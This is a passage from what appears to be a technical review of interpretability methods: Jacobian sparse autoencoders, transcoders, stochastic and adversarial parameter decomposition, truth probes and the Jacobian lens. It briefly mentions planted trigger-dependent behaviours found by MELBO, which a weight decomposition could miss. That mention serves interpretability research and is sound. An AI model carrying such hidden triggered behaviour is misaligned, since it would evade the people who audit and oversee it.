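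But the comparison counted how many entries exceeded fixed thresholds. If training had only halved the MLP's output, every entry would also have halved, and fewer would have exceeded the thresholds. The test for shrinkage compared different SAEs, so it doesn't rule this out for the comparison between trained and random models. Dividing the entries by the largest one, or by another measure dominated by large entries, would be a better test. Even then, the result could change if we stretched the activations along some features and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate, even though the model would still compute the same thing.

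The objection also has some merit because the SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly. The Jacobian describes connections between the latents, so it leaves out any dense computation that involves the reconstruction errors. The objection is stronger against transcoders because they replace an MLP with a wider network that has few active latents at a time, so the sparse computation takes place in the replacement.

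A transcoder can still resemble the MLP it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) proposes that many transcoder latents are really the MLP's own neurons. One latent in a transcoder for a Gemma model closely matched a neuron, and both responded to the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". This supports the view that the latent reflects the model's own computation, but it also shows that a transcoder can inherit a neuron's mixture of meanings. Parameter decomposition addresses the objection more directly by dividing up the model's weights.

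### Removing connections to see what matters

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested how many connections between latents a model needs. They trained pairs of SAEs around the MLPs of a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters. For each pair, they ranked the connections by importance, kept the top n, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original. Their score sums this divergence over values of n, so a lower score means fewer connections are enough.

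In total, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers, but 14% worse in the last. In the first layer they were about 600% worse, probably because the penalty was poorly tuned, but the scores there were too small to affect the total much. The overall gain is modest, especially since Fillingham and colleagues tuned the penalty for this score. They also could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes attention.

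Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, has no Jacobian penalty. Each layer's dictionary contains all the latents from earlier layers plus a new set, so a feature that persists through several layers can keep the same latent. Across whole transformer blocks, these SAEs scored 63% better than TopK SAEs relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms.

These results differ because the dictionaries differ in size. In the last block, the Staircase pair had 20 times as many possible connections as the ordinary pair. Its absolute score was 126% worse, but its relative score, which divides by the number of possible connections, was 89% better. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive latents can inflate the relative score, while the absolute score can favour small dictionaries with dense connections. Whether one set of features is more sparsely connected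 than another therefore depends on how researchers account for dictionary size.

### Sparsely connected transcoders

A Jacobian penalty shrinks weak connections but rarely makes them exactly zero, so a researcher still has to choose which ones to ignore. An early experiment on Pythia-70M avoided this choice by training transcoders in which any two latents are either always connected or never connected.

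The experiment used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, together with SAEs for the attention outputs. In its simplest form, the weight from one latent to a later one is

V = e·d,

where d is the direction that the earlier latent writes and e is the direction that the later one reads. Training multiplies each weight by a mask of 0 or 1 and penalises the number of 1s. The same mask applies to every input, whereas the connections in a Jacobian SAE can change from token to token.

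The masked network computes most of its activations from its own earlier latents, so it could reproduce the model's activations through a different computation, as an end-to-end SAE can. To discourage this, training also runs the same dictionaries on the model's real activations and keeps the two sets of results close. The network still takes its attention patterns from the original model, so the method does not explain how the model computes those patterns.

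The reconstruction error fell as the experimenter allowed more connections. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per latent, many latents had recognisable themes, such as countries and companies in news text, and their connections often made sense. But the error stayed high even without masking, and many latents never became active. The results are therefore too preliminary to show whether a language model's features have few connections.

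The number of connections also depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. Suppose a later latent responds to animals. If the earlier dictionary has a latent for animals in general, one connection is enough. If it has separate latents for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other animals, the later latent needs hundreds of connections, even though the language model is the same. Both the general and the specific directions may matter in different contexts, but a dictionary that uses both would count the shared part twice when it reconstructs an activation.

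*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a transcoder that is closer to an end-to-end SAE. It predicts the next layer's activation from a fixed number of latents, and this prediction then passes through the remaining layers to produce output probabilities. The fixed number limits how many latents are active at once, but not how many other latents each one affects.

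### Larger models

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses Jacobians in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, to separate strong directions from weak ones rather than to make connections sparse. It averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the final block over 1,000 prompts, then uses the result to divide the 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream into 1,536 "live" directions and 768 quiet ones. It trains some SAEs on the live part and others on the full activations.

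Averaging derivatives across contexts could hide some important directions. If a direction raises a later activation by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average derivative is zero. The method would treat the direction as having no downstream effect, even though it changes the later activation in every context. The local interaction basis avoids this problem because it stacks the Jacobians from different inputs instead of averaging them.

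*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) argues that penalties on dense Jacobians remain practical for common language models, because researchers can restrict the calculation to active latents and use efficient formulas. It cites as evidence the work of Farnik and colleagues, whose largest model had only 410 million parameters. Their work shows how to reduce the computation, but it doesn't show that the features would be equally good in a much larger model.

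Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input, and the formula from Farnik and colleagues does not cover these. They expect the formula to be fairly easy to extend, but gated MLPs may be less linear than ungated ones, in which case derivatives would predict the effects of finite changes less accurately. Suppose an input latent with value 2.5 feeds both functions, so that the output is its square. The derivative is 5, so the Jacobian predicts that lowering the latent by 1 will lower the output by 5. The output actually falls by 4, from 6.25 to 2.25.

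## What does decomposing weights by causal importance find?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, whereas SAEs and transcoders describe the network through the latents of a second network. Because the pieces are weights, a researcher can run the same network with any selection of them to see what it does.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives another reason to look in the weights. Training stores what a network learns in its weights, so they should contain the network's mechanisms, the basic computations that make up its algorithm. A mechanism may not correspond to a single neuron, attention head or layer. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers. The weights that implement it would still form one vector in parameter space, which has a dimension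 for every weight in the network.

These methods assume that a network doesn't need all its mechanisms on every input. Removing the vector for the colour of the sky should change the output on "The sky is", but not on a recipe for soup.

A piece of a weight matrix also defines directions in activation space. The simplest piece is a rank-one matrix, UVᵀ, which maps an activation h to (V·h)U, so its output depends only on the projection of h onto V and is always a multiple of U. Both V and U are therefore candidate directions, and evidence that the network uses the piece is also evidence that it uses them.

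### Faithful, minimal and simple pieces

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, starts with a set of vectors P₁, P₂ and so on, each as large as the whole network. Training gives these components three aims:

- Faithfulness requires the components to add up to the network's weights, θ. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and Σ_c P_c.
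- Minimality requires a few components to be enough for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, adds up the k components with the largest estimates to get κ(x), and penalises D(f(x|θ), f(x|κ(x))), the difference between the original output and the output with only those components.
- Simplicity favours components that involve few layers and have low rank. The loss is Σ|λ|^p, where the sum covers the singular values λ of every matrix in the active components and p is between 0 and 1.

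The third aim rules out a trivial answer, since the whole network counted as a single component would satisfy the other two.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has a column for each feature, and the network uses a column only when that feature is present, so the natural decomposition has five pieces. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives at most two pieces. The method found all five, and the columns it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones but were about 11% too short.

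The method was hard to use on larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the entire network, and the results depend heavily on k, which researchers would not normally know in advance. Errors in the gradient estimates also affect the results.

### Scoring how far a piece is removable

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents of individual weight matrices:

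W_l ≈ Σ_c U_lc V_lcᵀ.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the subcomponents can represent features in superposition. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into larger components.

In place of gradient estimates, the method gives each subcomponent a causal importance g on each input. A score of 0 means that one can remove any fraction of the subcomponent without changing the output, and a score of 1 means that all of it must stay. A small neural network predicts the score. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask,

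m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.95, the training removes at most 5% of the subcomponent.

The full loss is L_faith + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃L_min, where the coefficients β set the relative weights of the terms:

- L_faith = (1/N) Σ_l ‖W_l − Σ_c U_lc V_lcᵀ‖², where N is the number of weights. This keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrices.
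- L_random = (1/S) Σ_s D(f(x|W′(r_s)), f(x|W)), where W′(r_s) stands for the masked weights in random sample s. This penalises changes in the output. One sample per training step is enough in practice.
- L_layer = (1/LS) Σ_l Σ_s D(f(x|W₁, …, W′_l(r_s), …, W_L), f(x|W)), which makes the same comparison while masking only one of the L matrices at a time. It gives a less noisy signal.
- L_min = Σ_l Σ_c |g_lc(x)|^p, with p above 0. This pushes the scores towards 0. Without it, the predictor could score every subcomponent at 1 and never risk an error.

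Suppose a matrix sends (x, y) to (3x, 0.5y) and the data contain only two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subcomponent A produces the 3x and subcomponent B produces the 0.5y.

| Input | Importance of A | Importance of B | Output with A and B masked by m_A and m_B | Output required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (3m_A, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5m_B) | (0, 0.5) |

On the first input, m_A has to be 1, but m_B can be anything from 0 to 1. On the second input, the roles are reversed. The scores therefore add up to 1 on each input.

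The same matrix can also be split into one piece that reads x + y and another that reads x − y. On (1, 0), these pieces contribute (1.5, 0.25) and (1.5, −0.25). Removing half of the second piece changes the output from (3, 0) to (2.25, 0.125), so both pieces are important on both inputs. The scores now add up to 2, and the minimality loss is lower for the original split.

The example also shows that causal importance differs from effect size. For inputs of the same length, A moves the output six times as far as B, so a search for large effects would rank A first. But each piece is necessary on one input and removable on the other, so their causal importance scores are equally high. Steering makes a piece stronger than normal, but training never tests this because no mask exceeds 1.

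This difference protects the method from dormant directions, such as the one behind the patching illusion. The piece of the weights that reads a dormant direction receives 0 on every real input, so any fraction of it can be removed without changing the output, and its importance is always 0. But a mechanism that never operates on the training data also scores 0. A decomposition would probably miss the planted behaviours that MELBO found, such as the message about cheese, if its data lacked the trigger.

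### Why the masks vary

The online version of a later paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), explains why it isn't enough to remove every unimportant piece completely and check that the output stays the same. One could invent a separate component for every training input, choose its weights so that it alone produces the right output for that input, and give it an importance score of 1 for that input and 0 for all others. With all the other components off, this lookup table would perfectly reproduce the network's output on every training input, although it has nothing to do with the network's mechanisms. It would fail under random masks, because partly restoring the other components would ruin its output.

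Random masks can still miss serious errors. Suppose that half of 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each raise one token's score by 0.01, and the other half each lower it by 0.01. Under random masks the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.09. But if a mask keeps all the pieces that raise the score and removes all the others, the score rises by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found errors of this kind when they used random masks alone. An optimiser could choose masks for the unimportant pieces that made the model's predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, comes from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators. It keeps the random masks and adds a loss for bad ones:

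L_adv = max_r D(f(x|W), f(x|W′(r))).

Gradient ascent searches for the r that changes the output most, and training then adjusts the subcomponents and scores to reduce the damage.

The test would be too strict if the adversary were completely free. In a network that computes in superposition, many inactive mechanisms each add a little interference, and the network works because the interference mostly cancels. An adversary could stop the cancellation, as in the example with 1,000 pieces, and make every inactive mechanism seem important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't let the adversary tailor its choice to each text. In their evaluation, it must use the same r for a whole batch, so it can exploit only errors that recur in many texts.

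The method also penalises subcomponents that are important too often. A single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Separating the jobs doesn't reduce the total importance. The additional penalty is proportional to

Σ_c F_c log₂(1 + F_c), where F_c = Σ|g_c|^p over all tokens in the batch.

One subcomponent that is fully important on 500 tokens contributes about 4,480 to this sum, while two that are each fully important on 250 tokens contribute about 3,990 together. Training therefore favours the separation. A remainder term holds whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original weights. Its importance is 0 by definition, so the model has to work with or without it.

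### Known mechanisms in small networks

Stochastic decomposition recovered the columns almost perfectly in the network with five features and in a network with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The pieces were within about 1% of the correct length. The method also worked on networks that spread each computation over two or three layers, although those results varied with the random starting point.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested decomposition on a transformer with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first occurrence. To do this, the first layer has to mark that token as the one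 after the special token, and the second layer has to find the mark and copy the token to the end.

Stochastic decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six matrices that control attention each needed only one subcomponent, which was important almost only at the expected positions. The sixth matrix carries the identity of the copied token, which can be any of 128, and had 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith also found that the first layer locates the right position through its key matrix, which makes each token match the position code of the next one. When they withheld the position code from the attending token, its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

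The decomposed network's final outputs were nearly identical to the original network's, but the attention patterns in its first layer differed noticeably. The difference may not matter, because the model needs to attend correctly at only a few positions. At the other positions, attention becomes uniform if the method removes all the query and key pieces.

### A small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. On average, 205 had a score above 0 at each token.

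The table compares the model's prediction loss under different masks, without the remainder term. The last column shows what share of its original training the model itself had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
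| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Importance scores used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

Removing every subcomponent with a causal importance score of 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. The small set that remains therefore preserves much of the model's performance, but the removed subcomponents together also contribute to it.

The adversarial tests reveal a larger problem. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the worst masks make the model confidently wrong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not aim for complete robustness, but says the current level is lower than the researchers would like.

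Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. Their method damaged the predictions less for the same number of active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But they had trained their subcomponents to preserve the output and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activations. When they matched the training objectives, their method no longer had a consistent advantage, although the transcoders adapted more narrowly to whichever objective they were trained on.

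To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they discarded importance scores below 0.1, the subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents from transcoders trained on the output. The threshold changed this result a lot, though it hardly affects the prediction loss.

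The clearest advantage of adversarial decomposition over transcoders is that the number of units it uses depends less on the size the researcher chooses. A larger transcoder dictionary tends to split broad latents into narrower ones, so the latents it finds depend on its size. Over an eightfold range of available subcomponents, adversarial decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. This suggests that something in the model, together with the method's other settings, determines the number.

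Some subcomponents also describe computations that span several attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent have weights in several heads, and they interact most strongly for nearby tokens. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced average attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. Earlier work would have attributed this behaviour mainly to one head.

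### Is a predicted score evidence of use?

The importance scores are predictions from another network, which can be complex. In the first toy models, it was a tiny network that took a single number as input for each subcomponent. For the language model, it is an eight-layer transformer with about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the model under study. Its input includes the model's activations at every token, even tokens after the one being scored. Christensen and Smith explain why some context is necessary with the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" matters more for what follows "manager", but a predictor that processes one word at a time may give both the same score.

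A powerful predictor could convey the right answer through its choice of subcomponents. A case study in the online version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how misleading this can be. For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for a small set that preserved this prediction, without using random or adversarial masks. They found six. Four carry information about the princess forward, and the other two respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. These six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's.

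The six pieces also worked when "lady" replaced "princess", but they were sufficient only while the other pieces stayed off. When an adversary chose masks for the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included random and adversarial masks kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443.

One reply to the objection is that the predictor sets only a lower limit for each mask, and training repeatedly removes pieces to check the prediction. Too low a score damages the output, and too high a score increases the minimality loss. This is better evidence than a gradient estimate, but the check covers only masks sampled during training or found by the adversary. A researcher can test a claim about a particular piece by removing it directly. When the prompt was "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP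 subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so these pieces seem to specify the type of bracket.

Even a perfectly predicted score can misrepresent whether the network ordinarily uses a piece. Suppose that pieces A and B both supply an answer and either is enough. They cannot both score 0, because removing both would destroy the answer. But scoring one at 1 and the other at 0 passes every test and is more minimal than scoring both at 1, so a piece that the network uses may arbitrarily count as unimportant. If A and B instead cancel each other, both score 1, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not.

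A subcomponent can also be important without carrying a variable. One attention subcomponent in the language model's last layer works like a constant. Removing it destroyed the prediction of the closing bracket, while removing all the other output subcomponents of that attention layer at the same token lowered the bracket's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. The researchers think the constant subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations. This resembles the massive activations described earlier, which must be large but don't need to vary. Replacing a subcomponent's contribution with its average, in addition to removing it, would help distinguish subcomponents that matter because they carry a variable from those that matter because they supply a constant.

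### How much do the data and the objective decide?

The same weights can decompose differently on different data. In the example with the matrix that sends (x, y) to (3x, 0.5y), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) favoured pieces that read x and y. If the data had contained only (1, 1) and (1, −1), it would have favoured pieces that read x + y and x − y, because each input would then need just one of them. This is reasonable if a mechanism is whatever the network uses separately on its ordinary inputs. But a decomposition that fits one set of texts may not describe what the network does on another.

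Training a decomposition on very little data also risks building a new circuit instead of finding one the network already uses. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Most of the network's weights are unnecessary for these sentences, so training could build a smaller circuit from the spare subcomponents. To discourage this, they masked random subsets of the matrices, so that each subcomponent also had to work alongside the original weights. They found 96 active subcomponents, including a few in the first MLP that responded to the athletes' names. Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict his sport, with little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. These directions therefore matter to GPT-2 itself, but the test doesn't show that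 the other active subcomponents do.

Causal importance cannot separate mechanisms that are always active together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* shows this by inserting a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes two numbers on unchanged, into the network with five features. The method split the matrix into two pieces that were nearly always important. Pieces along any other pair of perpendicular directions would have added up to the same matrix and been equally necessary, so the two directions it found are not special.

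A larger toy network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Attribution-based decomposition had split the matrix that writes the neurons' output into 100 pieces, about one for each function. Stochastic decomposition split it into 50 pieces that acted together, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey concluded instead that the matrix is a single mechanism. They blame the earlier result on a poor choice of the hyperparameter k.

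One can accept this and treat pieces that always work together as one mechanism with several dimensions. This is a sensible definition of a mechanism, but it limits what the method shows about features. If two properties always require the same weights at the same time, nothing in the method leads it to give each property its own direction, even if the activations vary separately along two clear directions.

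The preference for few important pieces can also impose structure. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey set the coefficient on this preference, β₃, too high, the output matrix again split into roughly one piece per function. The importance scores fell well below 1 and the reconstruction got worse, which gave some warning. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced much of this splitting to a training detail that allowed slightly negative masks. Researchers can recognise such a mistake in a toy network because they know the right answer. In a language model, a different coefficient might give fewer pieces and a higher loss, and there would be no known mechanism to compare the pieces against.

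The rank-one pieces and the penalty on frequent use also build in assumptions about what a simple mechanism looks like. The online version acknowledges that no principled general measure of simplicity exists. The constant number of subcomponents partly answers this concern, because an objective that merely rewarded narrow pieces should produce more of them when there is room for more. Repeating the decomposition on a model with random weights, as Farnik and colleagues did with Jacobian SAEs, would also help check how much of the sparsity comes from the objective.

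### Larger models

The method has performed poorly on larger models so far. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied adversarial decomposition to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition. Their method pairs each weight piece with a latent that must also help reconstruct the activations, and a piece is on when its latent is active. Training requires the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the learning signal does not have to travel back from the model's final output.

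The table gives accuracy at finding an intruder among five texts, where chance is 0.20. It also gives the results of removing pieces that should affect one chosen SAE feature. For these removals, a ratio above 1 means the change was more concentrated on that feature than after removing random pieces.

| Model | Intruder accuracy, adversarial | Intruder accuracy, activation-supported | Removal ratio, adversarial | Removal ratio, activation-supported |
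|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Discarding low importance scores did not help adversarial decomposition in the two larger models. Adding the local learning signal improved the method's intruder accuracy only slightly, to 0.25 in Gemma and 0.24 in Qwen.

These results are strong evidence that the method does not yet transfer easily to models with billions of parameters, but weaker evidence against causal importance as a criterion. Cao and colleagues ran the comparison while proposing a rival method, and the removal test measures success by SAE latents, which favors pieces that training has tied to activations. They also decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues masked a whole model.

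Their method also lacks part of the appeal of decomposing weights, because its loss does not require the pieces to add up to the original matrix or the inactive pieces to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding objectives for these properties and found mixed or negative effects. A piece can therefore be interpretable and useful for editing without being a separate part of the original computation. Running both methods on all the matrices of the 67-million-parameter model, and applying the adversarial test to both, would show how much of the difference between them comes from scale and how much from the criterion.

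## What happens when representational and causal evidence disagree?

Researchers can sometimes decode a concept from a direction but find that changing the activations along that direction has no effect on the output. They can also find a direction that strongly affects the output when changed but has no recognisable meaning. Which evidence they should trust depends on what each test can miss.

Researchers can use the representational criterion to learn what a direction stands for and when it is active. If adding a direction makes a chat model refuse, the direction might represent a harmful request, a question the model can't answer, or a task outside its role, since all of these could lead to "I can't help with that". To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at which inputs activate the direction. A weak effect is also poor evidence that a network ignores a direction, because other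 components may compensate for its removal.

The main objection is that structure in the activations can come from the data instead of the network's computation. Even a network with random weights turns similar inputs into similar activations, so French and English texts can form separate groups although the network has learned nothing about languages. A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose a network stores "red" and "triangle" along orthogonal directions r and t, and later layers read each one separately. An SAE can describe a red triangle, r + t, with two latents of strength 1, which add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single latent along r + t would add only √2, or about 1.41. If red triangles are common in the data, the SAE may therefore learn a latent for them that no later layer reads as a unit.

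The causal criterion is stronger here because it concerns the computation itself. If each feature has its own output, intervening on r or t changes one output, while intervening on their mixture changes both. But the size of the effect alone may not distinguish the mixture from r or t, and it doesn't show what a direction represents or whether ordinary inputs ever activate it.

### Which latents make a truth probe work?

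In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence about the same latents. They started with a linear probe, a direction w whose projection w·h predicts some property of the input, here whether a statement is true. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label statements about cities, inventors and other subjects as true or false, but instructed it to answer incorrectly. At layer 20, the probe gave a random true statement a higher score than a random false one 98% of the time.

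One experiment compared two rankings of an SAE's 16,384 latents. The first used |w·d_i|, the alignment between the probe's direction w and the latent's direction d_i. The second used the average size of ∂M/∂z_i, where z_i is the latent's activation and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The rankings shared two of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give about 0.02 and 2.4, so the rankings are related, but their top latents mostly differ.

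Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of latents by subtracting their contributions, z_i d_i, from the activation.

| What the experimenters removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | 100%, by definition |
| 16 latents chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% to 6.8% | 16% |
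| 16 latents with the highest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% to 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing latents that were high in both rankings had about twice the effect of removing the top latents from either ranking. The size of the removal does not explain this, because the shared latents made up only 5.7% of the activation's norm, while the most aligned latents made up 13.9%. The advantage was smaller on statements not used for the rankings, where removing 28 shared latents changed 12.2% of answers and removing 28 latents that ranked highly only for alignment changed 8.5%.

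The learned mask complicates the case for combining the criteria. It selects a few latents that together reproduce the probe's reading on actual activations, so it accounts for how active each latent is, but it uses no gradients of the model's answer. Intervening on these latents still changed more answers than intervening on the shared set. Purely representational evidence can therefore be enough to identify influential latents, even though alignment alone predicted influence poorly.

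Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared latents localise the probe direction's effect, because removing these latents reproduces two-thirds of it. But removing them changed the probe's reading by only 5%, so much of the latents' effect may come from parts of their directions that lie outside the probe direction. Checking whether removing the latents and removing the probe direction changed the same statements would help settle this.

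It is also unclear whether the shared latents represent truth. When the experimenters removed them on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so the latents may just push the model towards saying "True". The random control is also weak, because most SAE latents are inactive at any one token and removing inactive latents has almost no effect. Removing random active latents with the same total norm would be a stricter control.

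### Downstream connections as a predictor of steering

Two latents can seem to represent the same concept and still have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two such transcoder latents in *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes from Anthropic. Both latents are active on text about the colour green and promote words for green. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

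The latent that had shown no effect connected mainly to later latents about hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in web pages. Suppressing it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Both latents mattered, but for different questions, and "green" was too broad a description of either.

Goel and colleagues find such connections with a measure called TWERA. It scales the overlap between what one latent writes and what a later one reads by how the two activate together on ordinary text, so the ranking reflects connections the model actually uses. TWERA thus combines causal evidence from the weights with representational evidence from the activations.

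The test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's response to a particular prompt when suppressed. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. If the correct latent ranked in place r out of n, the score was (r − 1)/(n − 1), so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

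| Information about each latent | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but prediction was still poor. With four candidates, a score of 0.355 would put the correct latent in about second place on average. The sample is small, and the experimenters chose groups in which the usual descriptions looked alike, so these results don't show how well such descriptions work for typical latents.

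### Does a latent have the same effect in every context?

The green latents show that testing a latent on one prompt can be misleading. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how every token's score changed. They compared the SAE's reconstruction of the activation with and without the latent, so the SAE's reconstruction error did not affect the comparison.

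Each context gives one vector of score changes. If the vectors all point in the same direction, the latent has a consistent effect. They might instead differ in sign, vary within a few dimensions, or scatter widely. In three kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the vectors rarely all pointed in the same direction.

Hoang and colleagues explain some of this variation by distinguishing value-like from pointer-like latents. A value-like latent carries fixed information, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copying the next word. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few dimensions, though usually more than one. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered.

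A latent with scattered effects may still be a feature. For example, a latent for copying should promote "enlarged" in a prompt where that word followed the pattern earlier, and a different word in another prompt. Its function would be the same in both prompts, even though its average effect on any one token might be close to zero. But a latent that mixed several unrelated features could also have scattered effects, so scatter alone does not distinguish the two cases.

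The two groups may also differ partly because of how the researchers chose them. They found the value-like latents by testing which ones could change a city's country, whereas they began the search for pointer-like latents with those active on correctly solved examples. This gave thousands of value-like latents for each SAE but only 4 to 78 for each pointer-like task.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens starts from causal effects and keeps only those that are consistent across contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, defines the direction for each token as a row of W_U J_ℓ. Here J_ℓ is the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the last layer, averaged across contexts, and W_U converts final activations into token scores. Averaging tends to remove the effects of operations such as copying, which promote different tokens in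 different prompts.

Applying J_ℓ to an activation, then the model's usual normalisation and W_U, gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle-layer lists include "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lists from the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of J-lens directions can reproduce almost any activation. The paper therefore considers only combinations of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients, and calls the set of these combinations the J-space. Combinations in the J-space describe only a small part of the activations, explaining at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explain. Most SAE latents also lie outside the J-space, including ones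 for loop variables in code and for page numbers in citations.

### What swapping changes

To swap two concepts, the experimenters measure an activation's coordinates along the two J-lens directions and exchange them. If the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

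Swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect earlier in the model than swapping answers such as "8", which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concepts before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A single swap can also affect several computations. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But while swaps worked in 42 of 48 tests with countries, they worked in none of the 48 tests with number words unless the experimenters doubled the strength of the swap. Number words may have no useful J-lens directions, or the model may handle small numbers in some other way.

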